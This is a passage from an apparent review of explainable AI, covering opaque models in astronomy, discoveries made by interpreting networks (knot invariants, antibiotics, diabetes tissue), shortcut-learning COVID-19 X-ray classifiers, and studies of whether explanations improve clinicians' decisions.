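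Sullivan could reply that evidence about causes is part of the link, which would make the disagreement partly about terminology. But Jensen's term is more informative, because "link uncertainty" might suggest that testing the model on more patients would help. Testing it on another 100,000 patients from the same simulated hospital would not reveal that insulin is harmless to the kidneys.

### Trusting a black box without explaining it

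Sometimes scientists want only a model's output. Doboszewski and Elder discuss the Event Horizon Telescope, a worldwide array of radio telescopes that astronomers use to image black holes. The array captures only a small part of the signal, so many images fit the data, and algorithms have to fill in what is missing. This takes a long time. The 2019 image of M87*, the black hole at the center of the galaxy M87, used data from 2017, and results published in 2025 used data from 2021. Neural networks could speed up the work, but nobody could follow how they filled in the gaps.

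Doboszewski and Elder think astronomers could trust such images anyway. They draw on computational reliabilism, a theory the philosopher Juan Durán developed with colleagues. It holds that people are justified in believing the results of a process that gives trustworthy results most of the time, even if they don't understand the process. Scientists can trust a microscope on similar grounds. According to Oh's summary, Durán's signs of reliability are how well people have designed and maintained an algorithm, how it fits with established science and expert judgment, and whether scientific communities have come to accept it.

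One success is a search for asteroid trails in Hubble Space Telescope images. Researchers trained a neural network on 1,488 trails that 11,482 volunteers had found, then used it to search the whole archive. The network found 2,487 new candidates, and astronomers confirmed 1,701 of them (68%). They did not need to know how the network worked because they could look at each candidate. This check keeps false trails out of the catalog, but it cannot reveal trails that the network missed.

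Doboszewski and Elder propose four conditions for trusting an opaque method:

1. Its training data cover a wide range of physically reasonable possibilities.
2. Researchers keep track of any bias that their choices may introduce.
3. Researchers test it in a domain that they have already explored by other means.
4. Its results agree with those of independent methods or other lines of evidence.

Varied training data and attention to bias are always necessary. If astronomers have also tested a method on familiar cases, they can use it to monitor black holes they have already imaged at a similar resolution. When they want to see something new, such as finer detail, they need its results to agree with those of independent methods.

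A model trained on narrow data can fail on data from other sources. In cosmology, a neural network could estimate the density of matter in a simulated universe to within about 10% from a single galaxy. But when researchers trained it on galaxies from one set of simulations, it failed on galaxies from another. They could not easily tell why, because the network is opaque.

PRIMO, a machine learning method, produced an image of the black hole M87* about twice as sharp as the one published in 2019. Its developers trained it on 30,720 simulated snapshots of black holes and chose the range of masses in those snapshots partly based on the 2019 results, so any agreement between the two images is weaker evidence than agreement between two unrelated methods. Doboszewski and Elder do not think astronomers should rely on any detail in the PRIMO image that is finer than the telescope can resolve.

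These conditions suit astronomy partly because photographing a black hole does not change it. But a hospital that acted on the pneumonia model's scores would have changed the care that those scores depended on.

Opacity can also do harm in astronomy, and Doboszewski and Elder find their clearest example in work that involved no machine learning. Astronomers interpret images of Sagittarius A*, the black hole at the center of our galaxy, by comparing them with complex simulations of hot gas around a black hole. They tested the simulations against eleven observed facts, such as the size of the source and how much its brightness varies. None of the standard models matched all eleven, although two matched nine if the astronomers set aside the facts about variability. Six more experimental models passed every test at first, but each failed at least one when the astronomers ran the simulations for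 longer.

The astronomers do not know what to fix. The models may leave out some of the physics, someone may have measured or applied one of the eleven facts incorrectly, or the numerical calculations may contain errors. If the astronomers could trace how each assumption affects the results, they could narrow down the cause. A method such as PRIMO, which learns from the simulations, could carry their unknown errors into its images of Sagittarius A*. Being unable to trace the effects of each assumption is less of a concern for M87*, because a clear group of simulations fits the observations.

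## Discoveries and faults found by explaining opaque models

The astronomers who searched the Hubble archive for asteroids needed only a network's output. In other projects, researchers also had to find out what a network was responding to so they could decide which theorem to try to prove, which molecules to test or which parts of an X-ray to be suspicious of.

### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in three-dimensional space. Mathematicians describe knots with invariants, quantities that don't change when you pull the loop around without cutting it. Some invariants are algebraic, such as the signature, which is a whole number. Others are geometric and describe the space around the knot. For most knots, this space has a natural curved geometry, with a definite volume and other features that software can measure. The two kinds of invariant come from different branches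 of mathematics, and very few results connected them.

Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, tested a hunch that a knot's geometry predicts its signature. They trained a neural network with three hidden layers of 300 nodes on geometric measurements of randomly sampled knots. On new knots, it gave the right signature 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing, and it was never wrong by more than 2. This was good evidence of a connection, but it did not show what the connection was.

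To find out, the team calculated the size of the gradient, |∂L/∂xᵢ|, for each measurement xᵢ, where L is the network's error on one knot, and averaged it over all the knots. A high average means that small changes in the measurement have a large effect on the error. Three measurements had especially high averages: the real and imaginary parts of a complex number μ, and the value of another number, λ. Together, μ and λ describe the length and direction of two loops on the surface of a thin tube around the knot. One loop, the meridian, circles the tube, and the other, the longitude, runs along it.

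A second network that used only these three measurements was about as accurate as the first. The team also retrained the network ten times to see how much the averages varied, which was sensible because attributions often change between training runs.

The mathematicians on the team had to combine the three measurements themselves, because the attributions did not supply a formula. They defined a new quantity called the natural slope, the real part of λ/μ. For a made-up knot with λ = 8 and μ = 1 + i, λ/μ is 4 − 4i and the slope is 4. In the data, the slope was roughly twice the signature, so this knot should have a signature of about 2. A linear model that used only the slope was right 78% of the time, the same as the network.

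The team then conjectured that the gap between the two quantities has a limit that depends on the knot's volume:

|2σ(K) − slope(K)| < c₁ vol(K) + c₂,

where σ(K) is the signature of the knot K, and c₁ and c₂ are constants. Several large datasets agreed with this, but it was false. The team found counterexamples by building knots from braids of a special form, which random sampling had been unlikely to produce. They then proved a corrected version:

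|2σ(K) − slope(K)| ≤ c vol(K) / inj(K)³.

Here inj(K) is the injectivity radius, which roughly measures how narrow the space around the knot is at its tightest point. Halving it makes the limit eight times as large, which allows for knots that violated the first version. The injectivity radius had received one of the next-highest attributions, so the explanation had already included evidence that it might matter, but the first conjecture left it out. *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021), a companion paper, gives the full proof. The proof uses ordinary geometry, and a mathematician could check it without knowing that anyone had used a network.

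Davies and colleagues used the same approach on a 40-year-old conjecture about Kazhdan–Lusztig polynomials, which are important in the study of symmetry. According to the conjecture, each polynomial can be calculated from a certain diagram of dots and arrows, even without the arrows' labels. A network predicted the polynomials fairly well from unlabelled diagrams. The team then looked up the labels of the arrows that most influenced its predictions and found that one type was more common than they expected.

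By thinking about why, they found a way to split each diagram into two parts and proved that one particular split yields the polynomial. They conjectured that every split of this kind works, which would settle the old conjecture for the groups they studied. A computer check of about three million diagrams found no exception, but this is not a proof, and some knots had already turned out to be counterexamples to the first version of their other conjecture.

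The computer scientist Ernest Davis has argued that deep learning played only a small part in the knot result and that conventional statistics would probably have been enough. The linear model's 78% supports this, since the relationship was close to a straight line once someone had thought of the slope. Davis accepts that the network mattered much more in the other case, where diagrams can have hundreds of thousands of dots.

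### A class of antibiotics

In a study published online in December 2023, Felix Wong, James Collins and colleagues searched for antibiotics that kill *Staphylococcus aureus*, including the drug-resistant strains known as MRSA. They tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory to see which stopped the bacterium from growing and which harmed human cells. They used the results to train graph neural networks, which treat a molecule as a set of atoms joined by bonds, and then scored 12,076,365 compounds with the networks.

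To find which part of a promising compound was responsible for its high score, the team had a program strip away atoms and bonds in search of a smaller piece that the network would still score highly on its own. They called such a piece a rationale. If many promising compounds share a rationale, they may belong to one structural class, a family of molecules built around the same core.

The team tested 283 compounds. Those that worked against *S. aureus* came disproportionately from the classes the rationales had suggested. Two compounds from one class looked especially promising. Each reduced the number of MRSA bacteria about tenfold in mice with skin infections and in mice with deep thigh infections.

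The rationales did not show how the compounds kill bacteria, because the networks had learned only from whether bacteria grew and human cells survived. Evidence of the mechanism came from further experiments. In the Broad Institute's *With AI, researchers identify a new class of antibiotic candidates*, Wong says there is "pretty strong evidence" that the compounds disrupt the proton motive force, a difference in charge and acidity across the cell membrane that bacteria use for energy. They do this without substantially damaging human cell membranes. The team passed its findings to Phare Bio, a nonprofit that planned to study the compounds' chemistry and possible clinical use.

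The network does score a rationale highly on its own, but it was trained on whole molecules, so its score for a fragment may mean little. The altered cases that LIME relies on raise the same doubt. The doubt mattered less here because the laboratory tests measured what the compounds did to bacteria.

Researchers can find a new antibiotic without explaining a network's predictions. In 2020, Collins's laboratory had reported another candidate, halicin, after testing molecules that a network ranked highly, without seeking explanations for the rankings. The rationales added information about what the successful molecules had in common, which chemists can use to design related ones.

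### Fat cells and type 2 diabetes

In the pancreatic tissue study from Oh's defense of post-hoc explanation, Lukas Klein and colleagues (2024) trained neural networks to recognize type 2 diabetes in images of the tissue. They had stained the tissue to show six proteins. Three were hormones from different cells in the islets, the clusters that help control blood sugar. Insulin marked beta cells, glucagon marked alpha cells and somatostatin marked delta cells. The other three proteins marked blood vessels, fat cells and nerves.

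Klein and colleagues used attributions and the networks' attention weights (numbers that control how much each part of the image contributes) to see which tissue mattered most. The most accurate network relied more on alpha cells, delta cells and nerves than on beta cells. This was surprising because beta cells make insulin and most accounts of the disease have centered on them.

The researchers then measured what they had seen in the heat maps, such as the density of scar tissue and the distance from an islet to nearby fat cells. Their statistical analysis allowed for age, sex and body mass index, and for differences between groups of patients and staining methods. Islets were significantly closer to fat cells in people with type 2 diabetes. One possible reason is that fat cells release substances that affect the islets.

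The result about distance is stronger because anyone with similar tissue and a microscope can check it without the network. It is still an association, so it does not establish that fat cells harm the islets. The result about beta cells depends more on the networks. As with insulin in Carriero and colleagues' simulation, a feature that helps a model predict a disease need not cause it. Beta cells could be failing in ways this staining does not show.

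### COVID-19 classifiers that relied on text

Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, several groups reported networks that detected the disease almost perfectly from chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the training data explained these results. The X-rays of patients with COVID-19 usually came from a different source than those of other patients, so a network could do well by recognizing the source.

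DeGrave and colleagues trained networks the same way as the published ones. In one dataset, the 112,120 X-rays of patients without COVID-19 came from a single US hospital, while the 408 of patients with it came from websites and figures in scientific papers. A second dataset should have been fairer, because all its images came from one region of Spain.

The networks had AUCs above 0.99 on new images from the same dataset. When DeGrave and colleagues tested them on the other dataset, the AUC dropped to 0.70 or 0.76, depending on the training dataset. The networks lost about half their advantage over guessing (0.5). Simpler models did no better. The drop remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

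To find out what the classifiers were using, the team made heat maps with a version of integrated gradients that averages over many baseline images. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they also highlighted arrows, the corners of the image and the letters that mark the left or right side of the body. The team then trained other networks to make negative X-rays look positive and positive ones look negative. These networks changed how cloudy the lungs looked, which is a real sign of COVID-19, but they often also added or removed letters. The classifiers usually gave the altered image the opposite label.

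Neither method proves that the letters affected the classifiers, so the team edited X-rays by hand and ran the classifiers again. The table shows three of these edits, with the networks' outputs converted from log odds to probabilities.

| Edit | Probability of COVID-19 before | Probability after |
|---|---|---|
| Put the letter marker from a positive X-ray on a negative one | About 1 in a million | 50% |
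| Put the marker from a negative X-ray on a positive one | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Move the shoulders in a negative X-ray to the top corners | 0.001% | 0.8% |

For comparison, the researchers swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size as the marker. Only four raised the negative image's score by more than the marker did. The other two edits changed the scores by more than nearly all random patches would have, but neither came close to changing the classification, so the networks must have used several cues at once.

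The drop in AUC on the other dataset had already shown that something was wrong. A 2018 study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, found a similar problem without a heat map. A network trained on X-rays from two hospital systems had an AUC of 0.931 on X-rays from those systems but only 0.815 at a third. Pneumonia was much more common in one of the two systems, and ranking patients only by which system they came from gave an AUC of 0.861.

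Testing at a new hospital can still miss some shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could recognize a patient's sex, and the direction the X-rays had passed through the body, equally well in both datasets. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both places, a network could use sex as a shortcut without scoring lower at the new hospital. The researchers therefore concluded that even the remaining half of the networks' performance was probably not all due to signs of disease.

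The researchers used heat maps to decide where to look and the edits to confirm what they found, so they did not have to work out what any node or layer was doing. In Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and Janizek recommend that each hospital in a study contribute both positive and negative cases, which removes the easiest shortcut. Janizek adds that better data made a big difference, but changing the network's design made little.

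A classifier without these shortcuts may score lower. *A Generalizable Artificial Intelligence Model for COVID-19 Classification Task* (2022) describes one with an AUC of 0.82 on later patients from its own hospital system and between 0.79 and 0.82 on three outside datasets. At a fixed threshold, it detected only about half of the cases. The underlying problem persists. *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) tested several modern designs on four public collections of chest X-rays, and all did significantly worse on collections other than the one they were trained on.

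### Explanations that reassured the wrong people

The developers of the early COVID-19 classifiers had access to explanation methods too. DeGrave and colleagues cite six papers whose training data had the same flaw, and three of them mention explanation or interpretability in their titles. A fourth describes COVID-Net, whose developers used an explanation method to check that the network was basing its decisions on relevant parts of the image and were satisfied that it was.

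DeGrave and colleagues audited networks they had trained themselves. They showed that networks trained in this way tend to use shortcuts, which the earlier explanations had not revealed, but they did not show that COVID-Net itself relied on text. According to the Allen School (2021), the computer science school where the team worked, several hospitals had installed COVID-Net, although it was unclear whether anyone used it to treat patients. DeGrave thought clinical use of such models was rare or nonexistent.

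The false reassurance comes partly from the many heat maps that do highlight the lungs. Janizek told the Allen School that a system may appear to behave well if people look at only a few X-rays, and that the problems become clear only when they look at many. A developer who hopes a network is sound can easily stop after a few good examples.

Heat maps are also poor at revealing some shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes models built to detect a single property of an image, such as its sharpness or contrast. If such a model can tell positive X-rays from negative ones, that property is a potential shortcut. Both properties were shortcuts in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in three datasets curated by medical professionals. Sharpness is a property of the whole image, so a network that used it might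 produce a heat map that covered the lungs and looked medically reasonable.

Adebayo and colleagues tested this kind of failure in 2022 by training networks to rely on artifacts added to images. Explanation methods were ineffective at revealing artifacts that the user did not already suspect, especially ones that were hard to see, such as a blurred background. Attributions also sometimes pointed to an artifact that the network did not use. DeGrave and colleagues overstate the reliability of their own heat map method when they describe it as guaranteed to give importance to important pixels and none to unimportant ones, given what Bilodeau and colleagues later proved about methods of this family. The hand-edited X-rays are much better evidence than this guarantee.

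### Reading a chess program and a protein model

These researchers all studied how a network's output depends on its input. Others have looked for new knowledge in the values a network computes between input and output. In 2025, Lisa Schut, Been Kim and colleagues published a study of AlphaZero, a program that became stronger than any human at chess by playing against itself. They looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned but people had not.

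The researchers started with positions in which AlphaZero had considered two lines of play and preferred one. They then searched for weighted sums of the network's internal values that were higher along the preferred line than along the other, and treated each sum as a candidate concept. They kept a concept only if another version of the network could learn it from examples and it seemed more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human ones.

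In the final test, four leading grandmasters tried to solve positions that illustrated the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new positions based on the same concepts. All four improved. They learned the concepts from examples, so nobody had to define them in words. But with only four players and no comparison group, it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from the concepts and how much from practice with AlphaZero's style of play.

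Also in 2025, Elana Simon and James Zou published a study of ESM-2, a network trained to fill in missing amino acids in proteins. They used a second network to separate its internal values into features, much as Anthropic's researchers did with a language model. Many features matched things biologists already recognized, such as the places where proteins bind to other molecules. One feature responded to a short pattern called a Nudix box. It also responded to a protein whose entry in a standard database did not list a Nudix box, and a second database confirmed that the protein had one. The feature thus helped identify an omission in the first database, but the pattern itself was already known.

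Unlike the methods in these two studies, attributions can point only to inputs that someone has supplied. The natural slope was not among the inputs to the knot network, so the mathematicians had to invent it after the attributions had narrowed their choices. If a network computes a useful combination of its inputs in its layers, a researcher could in principle find that combination directly by reading those layers.

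Researchers who find an unfamiliar feature can most easily work out what it means by comparing it with existing knowledge, which makes them more likely to rediscover what biologists know than to find something new. Schut and colleagues avoided this by discarding concepts that were common in human games, but the remaining concepts are easier to demonstrate than to state. Of the cases described here, the most substantial discoveries (the theorem and the antibiotics) came from explanations of outputs. Neither study of a network's internal values traced the whole route from input to output, so both are only partial examples of discovery by interpretation.

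### What the successful cases have in common

In every successful case, researchers checked the result in a way that did not depend on the explanation being right. The kind of check depended on whether the claim was about the world or the network. The theorem, the results in mice and the distances between islets and fat cells fit Oh's argument, because they would hold even if the explanations had misdescribed the networks. But the claim that a classifier relies on text is about the classifier, and it would be false if the heat maps were wrong. People who use explanations to find faults therefore need fidelity more than people who use them to find hypotheses, and they have to get their evidence by changing the input or the network.

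The researchers also combined many explanations. Davies and colleagues averaged gradients over a whole dataset of knots, Wong's team looked for rationales that many molecules shared, and DeGrave's team examined large numbers of X-rays. Averaging reduces the influence of any one misleading explanation, but it cannot remove an error they all share. A doctor with a heat map for only one patient cannot reduce errors this way.

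It also helped that the inputs, unlike v1 to v5 in the hospital score, were things the people involved understood. A topologist knows what a meridian is, and a radiologist knows that a letter in the corner of an X-ray has nothing to do with disease.

These cases do not show how often the approach works. Researchers who follow an attribution and find nothing have little reason to publish, so most failures go unreported. Davies and colleagues were unusually open about their failures. They add that their method only works where a computer can generate large numbers of examples and the patterns can be detected in them. Mathematicians can generate a million knots and test a conjecture on them in an afternoon, but a hospital with a plausible explanation of a rare disease may wait years for enough patients to test it.

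## What explanations do to clinicians' decisions

A doctor often has to decide quickly whether to follow a model's advice, whereas mathematicians and chemists could test what an explanation suggested before they believed it. The most informative experiments give clinicians the same advice with and without an explanation. If researchers compare explained advice only with no advice, they cannot tell whether the explanation contributed anything.

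### Adding an explanation to a prediction

In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation* (Jin, Fatehi and colleagues, 2024), 35 neurosurgeons in Canada, most still in training, graded brain tumors from MRI scans. Each scan showed either a grade II or III glioma or a glioblastoma, the highest grade. For each of 25 scans, the doctors first gave their own answer. They then saw a neural network's answer and could change theirs, then saw a heat map and could change it again. Their average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the prediction and 88.5% with the heat map as well. The first gain was statistically significant, but the second could easily have been chance (p = 0.35).

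Jin and colleagues think the heat maps failed because colored regions do not give a reason or describe any feature of the tumor. Poor fidelity is probably not the main reason, since they had compared 16 methods and chosen the one that best reflected the network's decisions. The doctors changed their answers only when they disagreed with the network, so their accuracy moved towards the network's 88%. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) report in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* that 31% of the changes the heat maps prompted were wrong.

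The neurosurgeons also rated from 0 to 10 how well each heat map agreed with their own judgment. In two of the examples that Jin and colleagues show, the map for an incorrect prediction scored higher on average (4.1) than the map for a correct one (3.1), so a doctor who relied on which map looked more sensible would have trusted the wrong prediction.

Dermatologists diagnosed melanoma more accurately with explanations in *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025). The 76 participants judged whether each of 16 magnified skin images showed a melanoma or a harmless mole. They first saw only a model's prediction for each image, then saw the same images with an explanation that named the features behind the prediction, in terms dermatologists use, and marked where they were. Average accuracy (counting melanomas and moles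 equally) rose from 79.9% to 82.7%, or about one more correct image for every two dermatologists. Thirty-four participants improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Because the explanations always came second, a second look at the images may account for some of the gain.

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) avoided this problem by randomly assigning 457 US hospital clinicians to see predictions with or without explanations. The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was responsible. A standard model's predictions raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The margins of error for the two gains overlap heavily.

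*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller study, in which eight clinicians chose insulin doses for 40 cases. The researchers compared these doses with those chosen by three specialists. The explanations listed how much each input, and each pair of inputs, contributed to the model's recommended dose. The clinicians' errors were smallest with explanations, but not significantly smaller than with the recommended dose alone.

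| Study | Measure | Alone | With advice | With advice and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jin and colleagues | Accuracy | 82.5% | 87.7% | 88.5% |
| Chanda and colleagues | Balanced accuracy | Not compared | 79.9% | 82.7% |
| Jabbour and colleagues | Accuracy | 73.0% | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| He and colleagues | Average error in units of insulin (lower is better) | 1.14 | 1.01 | 0.89 |

### How persuasion alone can raise accuracy

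Even a real gain in accuracy does not show that an explanation helped doctors to judge the advice. Suppose there are only two possible answers, as with the moles and the brain tumors. If the model is right in a share p of cases, adding an explanation changes a doctor's accuracy by

p × a − (1 − p) × b,

where a is the increase in how often the doctor follows correct advice and b is the increase in how often the doctor follows incorrect advice. An explanation that helped doctors to tell good advice from bad would make a positive and b negative. An explanation that was merely persuasive would make both positive.

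For example, suppose a model is right 88% of the time, like the one the neurosurgeons used, and explanations make doctors follow all of its advice 5 percentage points more often. Their accuracy rises by 0.88 × 5 − 0.12 × 5 = 3.8 points, although they are no better at spotting errors and now accept more of them. If all the advice is correct, persuading doctors to follow it can only improve their accuracy. This limits what we can learn from *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024), which tested only correct advice.

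An explanation that makes advice more persuasive does harm if the advice is usually wrong. Most alerts from Epic's newer sepsis model were false alarms, so making every alert more convincing would mostly make false alarms more convincing.

Explanations can easily persuade in this way because a post-hoc method explains whatever output the model gives. A wrong diagnosis comes with reasons in the same format as a right one, usually without any reasons against it. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "white box paradox" for the unwarranted trust that persuasive explanations can create.

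In one study, ten clinicians were asked whether they agreed with predictions about which COVID-19 patients needed to stay in the hospital. Each clinician saw ten cases with three kinds of explanation, and half of the predictions were wrong. The clinicians agreed with 86% of the predictions, so they must have accepted at least 72% of the wrong ones. However, a prediction counted as wrong if it differed from what the hospital had done during the pandemic, which was not necessarily the best decision. Every case came with explanations, so the clinicians might have agreed just as often without them.

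### Three ways for a language model to answer

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly divided 101 US radiologists into four groups. They all wrote down a diagnosis for the same 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, each with a short description and one or two CT or MRI images. One group had no help, and each of the other three saw GPT-4's answers in a different format: a single diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of the five most likely diagnoses with a short justification for each, or step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis.

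| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Their gain over the group without help | How often they followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 25% to 31% |
| List of five | 65% for the first, 80% for any of the five | 2.5 points (not significant) | 63% to 80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 points | 30% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether GPT-4's explanation was correct, and for the list they refer to the first diagnosis.

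The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped the radiologists recognize GPT-4's mistakes, but the figures only partly support this. The two groups followed wrong diagnoses about equally often. Those who saw the reasoning did better because they followed correct diagnoses somewhat more often (91% to 94% of the time, compared with 81% to 90% for the single-diagnosis group) and had one more correct diagnosis to follow, since asking GPT-4 to reason in steps improved its answers.

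Spitzer and colleagues tried two ways of separating the effect of the format from the quality of the advice. When they adjusted statistically for whether GPT-4 was right, step-by-step reasoning kept its advantage. When they kept only the cases in which all three formats were equally right or wrong, the groups scored 90% with a single diagnosis, 96% with a list and 94% with reasoning, and reasoning had no significant advantage. The second comparison is not conclusive, because it leaves out the cases where GPT-4's help could have made the most difference. Still, much of the gain from step-by-step reasoning may come from better advice.

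The results for the list are more worrying, because when GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists usually chose it anyway. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five looks complete, which discourages doctors from considering other diagnoses. But GPT-4 put a wrong diagnosis first in only seven cases, and these were not all the same cases it got wrong in the other formats, so the cases themselves may explain some of the difference.

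The experiment took place in late 2025 but used a version of GPT-4 from February 2024, which was by then well behind the best models. GPT-4 alone was still more accurate than any of the groups of radiologists. Radiologists who simply follow the advice will be right more often with a better model, and Spitzer and colleagues think lists might then become more useful.

More recent research has not filled this gap. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) describes a randomized experiment in which doctors received suggestions while still talking to a simulated patient. It reports a sign of over-reliance, but the experiment did not test explanations separately from the suggestions.

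### Wrong advice, and wrong reasons for good advice

Bad advice can mislead experts even when it comes without an explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

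Explanations are supposed to protect doctors by exposing a model's bad reasons. Jabbour and colleagues tested this by also showing their clinicians predictions from systematically biased models. These predictions lowered the clinicians' accuracy from baseline by 11.3 points when shown without explanations and by 9.1 points when shown with them, which was not a significant difference. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. The clinicians could therefore see evidence of the bias, but the explanations did not significantly improve their accuracy. The models date from 2022 or earlier, but a newer model would not necessarily make a heat map easier to interpret.

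Ud Din and colleagues describe similar results from other researchers. In a study of 92 radiologists who made 2,760 decisions about mammograms, heat maps, with or without added numbers, did not reduce over-reliance on incorrect suggestions. In another study, eye-tracking showed that doctors paid no more attention to explanations when the advice was unsafe than when it was safe.

He and colleagues tested the opposite situation, in which reasonable advice came with a bad explanation. In ten cases, they kept the model's recommended insulin dose but shuffled the explanation without telling the clinicians, so that body weight, for example, might be shown with another input's contribution. The benefit of the AI's help shrank and sometimes reversed, especially for junior doctors. However, the measure of benefit combined accuracy with confidence, so a lower score does not necessarily mean worse doses.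 It may reflect doctors sensibly losing confidence after reading nonsensical reasons.

He and colleagues had produced the unshuffled explanations in that study by revising the explanation method, but not the model, until experts agreed that the explanations made medical sense. In one case, the original method reported that a combination of blood sugar and insulin had lowered the recommended dose. The experts considered this wrong, so the researchers added a constraint, after which the method reported that the combination had raised the dose. If the original explanation was faithful, the constraint hid a fault in the model. A similar constraint could have made the pneumonia model appear to treat asthma as dangerous when it did the opposite.

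There is better evidence that explanations fail to prevent over-reliance than that they cause it. Jabbour and colleagues found no sign that explanations made a biased model more harmful. The strongest evidence that explanations cause over-reliance is the effect of GPT-4's lists, along with Rezaeian and colleagues' study of 28 clinicians, who diagnosed breast cancer less accurately when they received more detailed explanations. Ud Din and colleagues rate this study as having a low risk of bias.

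### What clinicians prefer

Clinicians generally like explanations but differ in which kind they prefer. In *How Best to Explain Machine Learning Models to Clinicians*, Brown, Oguss and colleagues (2026) showed 39 nurses and physicians the output of a neural network that predicts whether a hospital patient will die or need intensive care within 24 hours. Each prediction came with a feature attribution, a counterfactual and an if-then rule. Participants rated how much each explanation increased their trust on a scale from −2 to 2, and attributions averaged 0.54, counterfactuals 0.37 and rules 0.30. Participants also found attributions the easiest to understand, and seeing them more often changed participants' minds about which signs mattered most. Thirty of the 39 wanted to see only the few most important inputs, and 18 wanted several types of explanation together.

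Brown and colleagues recommend that developers prioritize attributions, but their study did not measure whether anyone made better decisions. The network rated all five patients as high risk, and a clinician who checked the cases agreed, so participants had no wrong predictions to reject. The extra trust might have been just as great if the network had been wrong. The attributions also came from integrated gradients, a method that Bilodeau and colleagues found to be little better than guessing for some of the inferences people draw from it.

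Other studies suggest that preference is a poor guide to accuracy. The clinicians in Bergomi and colleagues' study preferred SHAP because it was simple, but they accepted most of the wrong predictions. The radiologists who used GPT-4 rated the three formats about equally helpful, although their accuracy differed considerably between formats. Ud Din and colleagues also cite a study of 27 ophthalmologists, who often overestimated how well they understood explanations.

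Clinicians' trust in a recommendation does not always predict whether they accept it. *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (2026) was a pilot study in which most participants were nurses. Participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones.

### How strong the evidence is

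Ud Din and colleagues found 51 studies, up to November 2025, in which clinicians evaluated explanations of AI in medical imaging. Of these, 33 had ten or fewer clinicians. The reviewers judged 31 studies to have a high risk of bias and eight to have a low risk, automatically rating any study with fewer than ten clinicians as high risk. For each outcome, they counted how many of the studies that explicitly measured it found a benefit.

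| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Studies that found a benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Safety, such as resisting wrong advice | 6 | 2 |

The count for decisions is probably too favorable. It includes as a success the neurosurgeons' improvement from 82.5% to 88.5%, though nearly all of that came from the prediction and not the heat map. Some of the most impressive results also come from very few people. In *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* (2026), accuracy rose from 96.7% to 99.9% when radiologists saw heat maps, but there were only three radiologists, and they had already read the same scans without the maps.

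Ud Din and colleagues conclude that heat maps often improve clinicians' opinions of a system but rarely their decisions. They see more promise in explanations that use examples, such as similar past cases, or medical concepts, such as anatomical landmarks. The evidence for this is limited. The study they consider the most rigorous compared counterfactual images with two kinds of heat map in 118 people who were not medical experts. Two studies of example-based explanations that reported better diagnoses had only 16 and 10 participants. In the largest study of concept-based explanations, 46 clinicians at six hospitals mostly found the explanations useful, but this doesn't show that their decisions improved.

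Only four of the 51 studies took place in real or nearly real clinical work. In one, 45 emergency physicians received predictions and heat maps while treating patients who might have COVID-19, and did not change their diagnoses. In another, doctors at three centers became significantly better at grading narrowed arteries in the neck. Hardly any of the research followed patients to see whether they fared better.

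### Why the results differ

One likely reason is that doctors can check only some explanations against the patient. A dermatologist who reads that a mole has a certain feature in a certain place can look for it there. A radiologist can compare each step of GPT-4's reasoning with the scan. But a neurosurgeon who sees a highlighted tumor has usually found the tumor already, and the highlighting does not show how the tumor affected the network's output.

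Studies of prostate scans suggest the same. In one, ten radiologists rated heat maps and similar attributions poorly for trust, clarity and usefulness, while seven radiologists in another reported benefits from explanations based on medical concepts. Both groups were small, and the studies differed in more than the type of explanation.

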